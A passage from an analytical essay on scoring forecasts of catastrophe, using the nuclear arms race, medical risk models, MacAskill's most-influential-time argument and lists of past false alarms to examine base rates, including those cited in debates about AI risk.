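The other remedy is to subtract the unavoidable part of the score, so that the forecaster gains nothing by steering events towards a predictable outcome. The grader has to estimate that part from several outcomes under the same policy. Suppose a government shows restraint in 20 similar crises and 4 end in war. A 50% forecast of war gets (0.2 − 0.5)² = 0.09, minus a correction of 0.2 × 0.8 / 19, or about 0.008, for chance variation in a small sample. With only one crisis the formula divides by zero, so it needs at least two outcomes under the same policy,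 and the Cold War as a whole provides only one.

A government could also choose its policy by lottery and give more weight to forecasters' scores when a less likely policy is chosen. Forecasters would then have a reason to be honest about every policy that might be chosen. But Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, points out that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random. It's hard to imagine a government starting an arms race at random to grade its analysts.

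Hudson, who is mainly interested in AI forecasters, proposes making forecasters compete by giving each one her own score minus the average score of her rivals. Steering events towards something predictable then gains her nothing, because it helps everyone equally. Suppose restraint has a 50% chance of working, but two forecasters both falsely put it at 20%, and the government acts on the more favourable forecast for each policy. If one of them switches to the true figure, the government chooses restraint, and her expected score is 0.09 higher than her rival's.

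Hudson proved that if all the forecasters know the true probabilities, this competition leads the government to choose the best policy and the forecasters to be honest about what will happen under it. Experts on nuclear war don't know the true probabilities, and they would still have little reason to forecast carefully what would happen under the policy the government rejects.

### Which branch the superpowers took

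Suppose an analyst in 1960 forecasts a 60% chance of nuclear war by the end of 1975 if the arms race is unrestrained, and a 10% chance if there is restraint. No war occurred. If the superpowers showed restraint, only her 10% forecast can be graded, and its Brier score is 0.01. She would have received the same score if she had put the risk of war under an unrestrained race at 11% or 99%, so the outcome can't show whether her warning about such a race was right.

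But if they raced, her 60% forecast scores 0.36. So we have to decide which branch history followed, and it seems to have followed both. The superpowers kept building missiles, but they also signed the partial test ban and, by the early 1970s, were agreeing to limit their arsenals.

| What counts as restraint | Did it happen by 1975? | Forecast graded | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any signed limit on nuclear weapons or tests | Yes | 10% | 0.01 |
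| No growth in the number of long-range missiles | No | 60% | 0.36 |
| International control of all nuclear weapons | No | 60% | 0.36 |

The analyst's penalty is 36 times as large under the second and third definitions as under the first, although the facts are the same. Russell and the Oak Ridge scientists meant something close to the third, so by their own standard the world took the dangerous branch, and that tested their warnings. A warner who asked only for some agreement to slow the race can say that such an agreement was reached.

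Scoring each year separately doesn't avoid the problem. The arms race was most clearly unrestrained from the first Soviet test in 1949 to the test ban in 1963. Even if the risk of nuclear war was 5% a year, the chance of getting through those 14 years without one was about 49%. The years with agreed limits were also free of nuclear war, so comparing the two periods can't show how much difference the limits made.

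### How doctors estimate untreated risk

Doctors face a similar problem when they use a risk model to decide whom to treat. If the treatment works, fewer of those patients fall ill, and the model appears to have overestimated their risk.

In *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure*, Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues (2025) compared two standard models of the risk of heart attacks and strokes. They followed 193,885 Californians for up to ten years. None had taken statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, in the two years before the study. The results below are for patients whose forecast risk was between 7.5% and 10%, a level at which American guidelines recommend statins.

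| Patients | Older model: forecast | Older model: observed | Newer model: forecast | Newer model: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8.7% | 4.5% | 8.6% | 8.1% |
| Never given statins | 8.6% | 8.3% | 8.6% | 13.5% |
| Given statins | 8.7% | 3.0% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

The older model seems to predict twice the actual risk across all patients, but it was nearly right about the untreated ones. The newer model looks much more accurate overall but badly underestimated the risk for untreated patients. Similarly, a forecaster who correctly expected peace after 1945 might have been badly wrong about the danger of an arms race without limits.

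The comparison is flawed because the statins were not assigned at random. Patients who had a heart attack early also had less time to start taking them, which probably makes the untreated group look worse. Even among untreated patients, the older model overestimated risk in the highest group, predicting 17% against an observed 13.3%.

Researchers have more careful ways to estimate risk with and without an intervention. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) used data on 2,045 Dutch dialysis patients, some of whom later received a kidney transplant. It estimated that about 43% of 50-year-olds starting haemodialysis would die within ten years if transplants remained as available as before. If nobody received a transplant, the estimate was 59% to 62%, depending on the method.

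One method is to stop following patients when they receive a transplant and give more weight to similar patients who are still waiting. If three out of four similar patients have had transplants, the fourth counts four times. With enough patients, this reconstructs a group in which nobody had a transplant.

The reconstruction depends on three assumptions. Exchangeability, the assumption discussed earlier, means that no confounding remains after the researchers adjust for everything they measured. Positivity means that every kind of patient includes some who went untreated. Consistency means that an untreated patient's risk would be the same in a world without transplants as it is in this one. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Invited Commentary*, instead favour correcting the risk model with treatment effects measured in clinical trials.

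Forecasts of how patients would fare under a particular treatment are difficult to check, even with data on thousands of patients. The standard methods don't apply when some of those patients had a different treatment, so Keogh and Van Geloven (2024) developed new ones in *Prediction Under Interventions*. *Making predictions under interventions*, a study of heart disease in New Zealand, warns that counterfactual models rely on assumptions that nobody can verify.

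The Cold War fails all three assumptions, or at least gives no way to check them. Exchangeability is doubtful because the fright of the Cuban missile crisis, which helped produce the test ban less than a year later, may have made leaders more careful in other ways. Positivity fails because there was only one pair of superpowers, and no second pair went through 1965 without a test ban. India and Pakistan are another hostile nuclear pair, but they have a different history and much smaller arsenals. Leaders who knew there were no limits might have behaved more cautiously, which would break consistency.

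Nobody can run a controlled experiment on arms races, so any estimate of what an unrestrained race would have done has to come from a theory of how wars start. Scientists could simulate a world without regulation of ozone-depleting chemicals because they had tested the chemistry in laboratories, but no theory of how frightened governments behave has been comparably tested.

### A warning that someone could grade

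The essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* also recommends making separate forecasts with and without a response, because the gap between them shows how much people could achieve by acting.

Two forecasts wouldn't have been enough in 1960, because what happened fell between them. The analyst needed branches that covered every possibility and that a stranger could tell apart using public facts. She should also have estimated how likely each branch was, taking into account that governments would read her forecast. With invented figures, her warning about the years to 1975 might have looked like this.

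| Branch | Chance of this branch | Chance of nuclear war on it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither superpower adds long-range missiles | 10% | 5% |
| At least one adds missiles, but they sign limits on weapons or tests | 50% | 15% |
| At least one adds missiles, and they sign no limits | 40% | 40% |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives an overall chance of war of 24%. The superpowers took the middle branch and there was no war, so her 15% forecast of war on that branch gets a Brier score of about 0.02, and her overall 24% gets about 0.06. Graders could also score the chances she gave to the branches.

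Her 40% for a race without limits would remain ungraded, but exaggerating it would now worsen her score. If she had raised it to 90%, her overall forecast would have risen to 44%, and its penalty would have more than tripled to 0.19. She could have avoided this by calling a race without limits very unlikely, but then her warning would have alarmed few people.

She could also have forecast a measurable sign of danger, such as the number of serious false alarms. Suppose the reasoning behind her 40% implied three a year on the middle branch and six a year on the last branch. Over 15 years, the middle branch should have produced about 45. If only five later turned up in the archives, readers would have good reason to doubt the 40% as well, even though the race it described never happened.

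## Entering the nuclear case in a base rate

Scoring every forecast of nuclear war fairly would still not settle whether the early warners lived in a decisive era. If a surgeon says that the next two hours are the most dangerous of a patient's life, the patient's survival doesn't make the surgeon wrong.

A forecast of catastrophe can also come true in an era that wasn't decisive. MacAskill notes that in 1600 nobody knew about the danger from supervolcanoes or could have done anything about it. If an eruption had killed everybody that year, a preacher who had announced the end of the world would have been right, but nobody alive would have had any unusual power over the future.

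### What would make the claim false

Under MacAskill's definition, a time's influence depends on how much good people could expect to do with their resources, not only on the size of the danger. Suppose the risk of nuclear war in one decade is 20%, and the best available campaign would lower it by 0.01 percentage points. In another decade the risk is only 2%, but a campaign of the same size would lower it by 0.5 percentage points, which makes the safer decade 50 times as influential.

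The claim that 1945 to 1963 was decisive would be false if nobody could have done much about the danger, if people at the time couldn't have worked out what would help, or if a nuclear war would have made little difference in the very long run. MacAskill gives some reason to take the last possibility seriously when he argues, in discussing asteroids, that humanity would very probably rebuild an advanced civilisation after losing one. Several peoples invented agriculture independently, and the step from farming to industry took only thousands of years. A single American mine still holds more recoverable coal than the whole world used between 1770 and 1830.

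If the same is true after a nuclear war, Russell could have been right that war was coming but wrong about what it meant for humanity's future. A setback of 5,000 years would be horrific for the people who lived through it, but it would be a tiny part of a future lasting hundreds of millions of years. The loss could still be large if the new civilisation had much worse values than the old one, or if too few people survived to rebuild.

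Parfit's version is harder to disprove. He claims that humanity will survive its time of greatest danger if people act wisely for a few centuries. He would expect peace in 1963 if people had acted wisely up to then. It would count against him if humanity stayed safe however foolishly people behaved, or if a much later period turned out to be far more dangerous, but nobody will be able to check either for centuries.

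### Mogensen's objections to the definition

MacAskill's version is easier to test, but it causes problems for judging the early nuclear age. Mogensen points out that because this version assumes a vast future, people who knew they lived at such a hinge would have no urgent reason to prevent extinction. Similarly, a war that killed everyone in 2050 would make it false that 1945 was the hinge, although the war would seem to confirm what the early warners feared.

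Mogensen suggests requiring only that the expected future population be vast, which allows for a real chance of extinction. But under that requirement, MacAskill's prior of one in a million trillion is too low. If there is a 10% chance that the present generation is the last, the prior is at least 10 trillion times higher.

It's also unclear how ignorance affects influence. MacAskill treats gaps in knowledge, such as the late discovery of nuclear winter, as a reason to think that earlier people had less influence. Yet he says that the probabilities in his definition are our own. By our probabilities, someone who prevented a nuclear war in 1955 did more good than they could have known. Mogensen objects that people who don't know how much good they can do may still be able to do just as much.

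Mogensen considers a repair in which we imagine that people at the time had tried to do as much good as possible, let them choose by their own beliefs, and judge the choice by ours. The answer for the nuclear age would depend on which remedies they would have chosen. An altruist in 1948 who agreed with Russell might have spent everything on promoting an ultimatum to the Soviet Union, which could have started a war. Ten years later, the same person might have paid for the campaign against nuclear tests. The two dates could therefore score very differently, even if the danger was the same.

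Another difficulty is that the definition covers direct spending but excludes investment, which for MacAskill includes time spent increasing the number of impartial altruists. But in a footnote he seems to treat shaping lasting values as direct spending, and Mogensen sees no good reason for that distinction. The early warners spent most of their effort on changing people's minds. If that was investment, most of their work is irrelevant to how influential their time was, but if it was direct spending, the taboo against using nuclear weapons may be the best evidence that the time was influential.

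MacAskill's practical question, whether to give now or save, also sets a high bar. £1,000 invested in 1955 at 5% a year after inflation would have grown to about £32,000 by 2026. Spending the money on peace in 1955 was the better choice only if £1 did more than 32 times as much good then as it does now. It may well have, because few people were working on the problem. Shulman also observes, in the comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, that a nuclear war would probably destroy a fund saved for the future.

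### One period of danger or two

If only one century can be the most influential ever, people who now say it is the twenty-first must accept that it was not the twentieth. The nuclear alarm then counts as one more false claim, however dangerous the Cold War was.

MacAskill thinks people have more influence today than they had in 1920 or 1970, mainly because scientific and moral knowledge has grown. In 2019 he went further and wrote that an altruist a few decades earlier wouldn't have thought of the risks from AI or engineered diseases. Shulman replied that Alan Turing and other pioneers had discussed the dangers of AI, and that many anti-nuclear scientists had also worried about germ warfare. MacAskill conceded his claim was "at least too strong, and probably just wrong".

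But people who gave warnings in 1945, such as Attlee, and people who worry in 2026 may be talking about the same period. On what MacAskill calls the Time of Perils view, after a phrase of Carl Sagan's, humanity entered an age of unusual danger when it invented nuclear weapons, and will leave it within a few centuries if it becomes wise enough or spreads to other planets. Parfit's "next few centuries" could easily be part of the same age.

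There is a good argument that such a period must exist for humanity to have a long future. Shlegeris (2020), in *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history*, supposes that nuclear weapons alone carry a 0.1% risk of extinction per century. If that risk never changed, humanity would have about a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 centuries and less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting 10,000. Anyone who believes that the current risk is this high and that humanity has a vast future ahead must therefore expect the risk to fall, which makes the years since 1945 unusually dangerous.

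Shlegeris adds that the present is surprising because it comes so early in a long history. If a tenth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, being in the most influential century is only ten times as surprising as being among the first 100 billion people. Someone who accepts that we are that early has already accepted most of the coincidence that MacAskill finds suspicious.

If 1945 and 2026 belong to one period, the nuclear alarm can't be an independent entry in the track record, because the claim about 1945 is true only if the claim about today is also true. Counting the alarm as a past success to support today's claim is therefore circular, and counting it as a failure assumes that today's claim is false.

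### Five ways to enter the case

Suppose, though, that the two claims are separate, and that a list of ten decisive-era claims contains nine plain failures and the early nuclear alarm. There are at least five ways to enter the alarm in the base rate.

| Entry for the nuclear alarm | Claims that proved right | Base rate | Estimate for the next claim under Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 0 of 10 | 0% | 8% |
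| Success | 1 of 10 | 10% | 17% |
| Left out | 0 of 9 | 0% | 9% |
| Fraction, here 0.4 | 0.4 of 10 | 4% | 12% |
| Range | 0 to 1 of 10 | 0% to 10% | 8% to 17% |

The last column adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so that a short run of failures doesn't make the next claim look impossible. Changing the nuclear entry from failure to success doubles the estimate. On a list of 100 claims where the other 99 are plain failures, the estimate would also double, but only from 1% to 2%.

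The fraction should be the probability that the claim was true, and the most relevant evidence for that is the evidence about the size of the danger. Someone who starts with equal confidence in the five yearly risks considered earlier ends up giving a probability of about 41% to a risk of 1% or more. If they think a 1% yearly risk is enough to make an era decisive, they could enter 0.4. Someone whose threshold is 0.1% a year would enter 1. The probability of necessity, which came to about 15% on the invented figures for the four explanations of the peace, is less relevant. It is the probability that the warnings made the difference, and an era can be decisive even if the warnings achieve nothing.

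Any of these entries might seem reasonable for a single doubtful case. Their biases show when a historian applies the same rule to every such case. Suppose people hear 100 warnings, 40 of them about real dangers. They prevent 30 of the 40 real disasters. They also take precautions against 30 of the 60 imaginary dangers and ignore the other 30. The historian sees 10 disasters, 60 quiet outcomes that followed precautions, and 30 quiet outcomes that didn't. The correct base rate is 40%.

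| Treatment of the 60 quiet outcomes after precautions | Resulting base rate |
|---|---|
| All failures | 10% |
| All successes | 70% |
| All left out | 25% |
| Half a success each | 40% |
| Range from all failures to all successes | 10% to 70% |

Counting averted disasters as failed warnings penalizes people for preventing them. If people had prevented all 40 disasters, the base rate would have been zero, and the ozone warning would have counted as a failure, just like the bicycle scare.

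Counting every warned catastrophe that did not occur as a successful warning rewards panic, because a warner could never be wrong as long as somebody spent money on precautions. The forecasters who expected Y2K to bring down civilisation would be scored as entirely right.

Leaving the cases out can bias the base rate in either direction, because it removes the warnings that people took most seriously. In the example, leaving them out lowers the rate to 25%, but it would have raised the rate to 67% if people had taken precautions against 55 of the imaginary dangers.

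The fraction gives the right answer here only because half of the 60 dangers were real. A historian who entered 0.15 for each would get 19%. Circular reasoning is also a risk, because someone who already thinks warners are alarmists will choose low fractions and then cite the low base rate as evidence of alarmism. It helps to set each fraction from evidence about that danger, such as the chemistry of ozone, before adding up the list.

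The range avoids false precision, but "10% to 70%" is of little use to a forecaster who needs one starting number. A range works better when one or two cases on the list are doubtful than when 60 are.

### Rerunning MacAskill's estimate

A list of claims gives the share that proved right, but MacAskill's calculation depends on how often people who did not live at the hinge had evidence that seemed to show they did. In the caretaker's case, the first number is the share of alarms that were fires, and the second is the share of nights without a fire on which an alarm went off. Anyone who used both numbers to judge the same claim would count some of the evidence twice.

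MacAskill's figure of 0.01 corresponds to one misleading century in the past 100. Adding the nuclear age as a second raises the figure to 0.02 and lowers the Bayes factor from 100 to 50.

| Prior that this is the hinge | Result with one misleading century | Result with two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 34% |
| 1 in 20 (Ord) | 84% | 72% |

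Someone who shares MacAskill's prior can ignore the difference, since the hypothesis stays very improbable either way. With a prior of 1 in 100, the same change lowers the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to about 33%. Entering the case as a fraction gives a probability between these two. If there is a 40% chance that the signs in the nuclear age were genuine, the expected number of misleading centuries is 1.6, the Bayes factor is 62.5, and the probability falls from 50% to 39%.

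Adding the nuclear case might also leave the base rate unchanged. MacAskill includes the two world wars among the times that might have looked like the hinge, and the nuclear age began in the same century. If the twentieth century is already the one century he counts as misleading, the nuclear case doesn't add another. And if the nuclear age and the present are parts of one dangerous period, the evidence didn't mislead anyone.

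MacAskill himself says that one misleading century is a very low count. His list of candidates starts with the founders of the great religions and includes the Reformation and the industrial revolution. If ten past centuries had misleading signs, the Bayes factor is only 10, and adding the nuclear age lowers it to about 9. With a prior of 1 in 100, the posterior probability falls from 9.2% to 8.4%. Whether the nuclear alarm counts as misleading therefore matters most to people who think misleading signs have been rare.

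People have made the opposite mistake too. One reader of the 2019 post mentioned the Roman poet Lucretius and Isaac Newton, who both seem to have explained away the rapid progress of recent times by arguing that humanity, or civilisation, was young. MacAskill replied that such misses give him no reason to raise his estimate. He is right about the arithmetic, because his calculation already assumes that people at the true hinge would certainly see signs of it. If only half of them would, the Bayes factor halves, just as it does with a second misleading century.

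### How people compile the lists

These calculations assume a fair list, but popular lists of technological scares are rarely fair. Many mix fears of very different sizes. Rulers feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and Victorian doctors worried that jolting trains might drive passengers mad. Neither group predicted the end of humanity, and the rulers were partly right. Suppose a list has 95 local fears, all false, and five claims about humanity's whole future, one of which was true. The base rate is 1% for the whole list but 20% for the five claims that resemble the one in dispute.

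Compilers also choose cases by how they turned out. The most careful check of such a list covers health and environmental rules rather than decisive eras. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, published by the European Environment Agency in 2013, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected danger didn't exist.

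Only four cases passed: the American swine flu programme of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real dangers, including acid rain. Critics had called it harmless to forests, but an American government programme reported in 1996 that it had damaged high-altitude spruce and fir forests. Hansen and Tickner thought another third, including mobile phones, were still unresolved. Most of the rest were alarms that no regulator had acted on, or cases where critics had defined the danger too narrowly.

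The share of false alarms depends heavily on how the unresolved cases are counted. If "about a third" means 29 cases, the share among the real, unresolved and false cases is 53% when the unresolved ones count as false, 6% when they count as real and 12% when they are left out. The nuclear alarm poses the same problem, except that more laboratory work could not settle it, whereas such work could settle whether mobile phones are harmful.

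Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are few compared with warnings that people wrongly ignored. Their sample can't establish that, because they began with cases already called false alarms and left out false alarms that regulators ignored. The agency's earlier volume had the opposite bias, because all its case studies were about unheeded warnings. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution, but found none of the suggestions suitable.

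Any list of predictions of human extinction is selected by outcome, because people can compile one only if humanity has survived. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, avoided the same bias for events that destroy planets by using the ages of other planets. If such events were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but Earth formed fairly late. They concluded that destruction from outside happens at most once in a billion years. We can't make a similar comparison for nuclear war, because we know of no other civilisations that have built nuclear weapons. Every extinction prediction on any list will therefore have failed or still be open, however good its reasoning.

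It isn't clear that people have often thought their age decisive. Another reader of *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* suspected that for most of history people saw the world as stagnant or cyclical, and that they were right. Religious groups that expected the end of the age are an exception, but it's debatable whether they belong in the same reference class as physicists who had built a bomb.

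A better list would collect what people said at the time, without regard to what happened next, and would include those who said their age was ordinary. It would also record whether the warners had worked on the technology and whether their argument could have survived an expert's criticism when they made it. Nobody seems to have compiled such a list for decisive-era claims. The nuclear alarm would stand out because some of the first people to raise it had helped make the weapon.

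### The record in the debate about AI

People who disagree about the dangers of AI often argue from lists of this kind. Some sceptics point out that people once feared coffee, trains and electricity, and conclude that the fear of AI is equally baseless. Others usually reply that people worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol. The sceptics' argument works only if needless panics are more common than neglected dangers, and nobody has shown that they are.

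Sceptics could improve the argument by listing only claims that a technology would end civilisation, but they would then have to include the nuclear alarm, since it is the closest match. Even if they counted it as a failure, a list of ten failures would give the next claim an 8% chance of being true under Laplace's rule. That estimate falls below 1% only after 99 failures in a row. Anyone who is much more confident than this that AI is safe needs arguments about AI itself.

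MacAskill argued that people who find it hard to believe they live at the most influential time should also reject the theory that a superintelligent AI will soon settle the fate of the universe. His argument depends mostly on his tiny prior and not on a list of scares, so how he counts the nuclear case makes little difference.

People who worry about AI like to cite the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms. Within about a day, Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The example is a fair warning against trusting experts who call superintelligence impossible, but it is only one case, chosen for how it turned out. Experts have also correctly said that perpetual motion is impossible.

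The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the danger of superintelligent AI, answers sceptics on a page titled *Aren’t people always panicking and overreacting to things?* The page agrees that people sometimes panic over nothing, but cites nuclear war as a real threat that never came about because "humanity rose to the occasion". It cites the ozone layer as a similar case.

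The ozone warning is easier to enter as a success than the nuclear one. Scientists can simulate what would have happened to the ozone layer without a treaty, but the nuclear case depends on whether human effort prevented a war, which Mueller and Pelopidas would both dispute for opposite reasons. The page's argument doesn't need the nuclear case, because it concludes only that some warnings are about real dangers and that people have to examine the details of each one. The ozone case is enough to show this. Sceptics who argue from a track record need much more evidence, because their claim is about how often warnings are right.

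Both sides should also apply their rule to cases they would prefer to score differently. If the nuclear alarm counts as a failure because no war came, the ozone warning does too. If the alarm counts as a success because people took precautions, so do the predictions that Y2K would end civilisation.

According to the same supplement, people can overreact and underreact at once, as when countries built huge battleships for a war in which they would need aircraft carriers. Both kinds of error occurred in the early nuclear age. American officials greatly overestimated how many countries would soon have the bomb, but most of Kennedy's advisers underestimated the danger of attacking Cuba. A track record that gives each era a single score can't show both errors.
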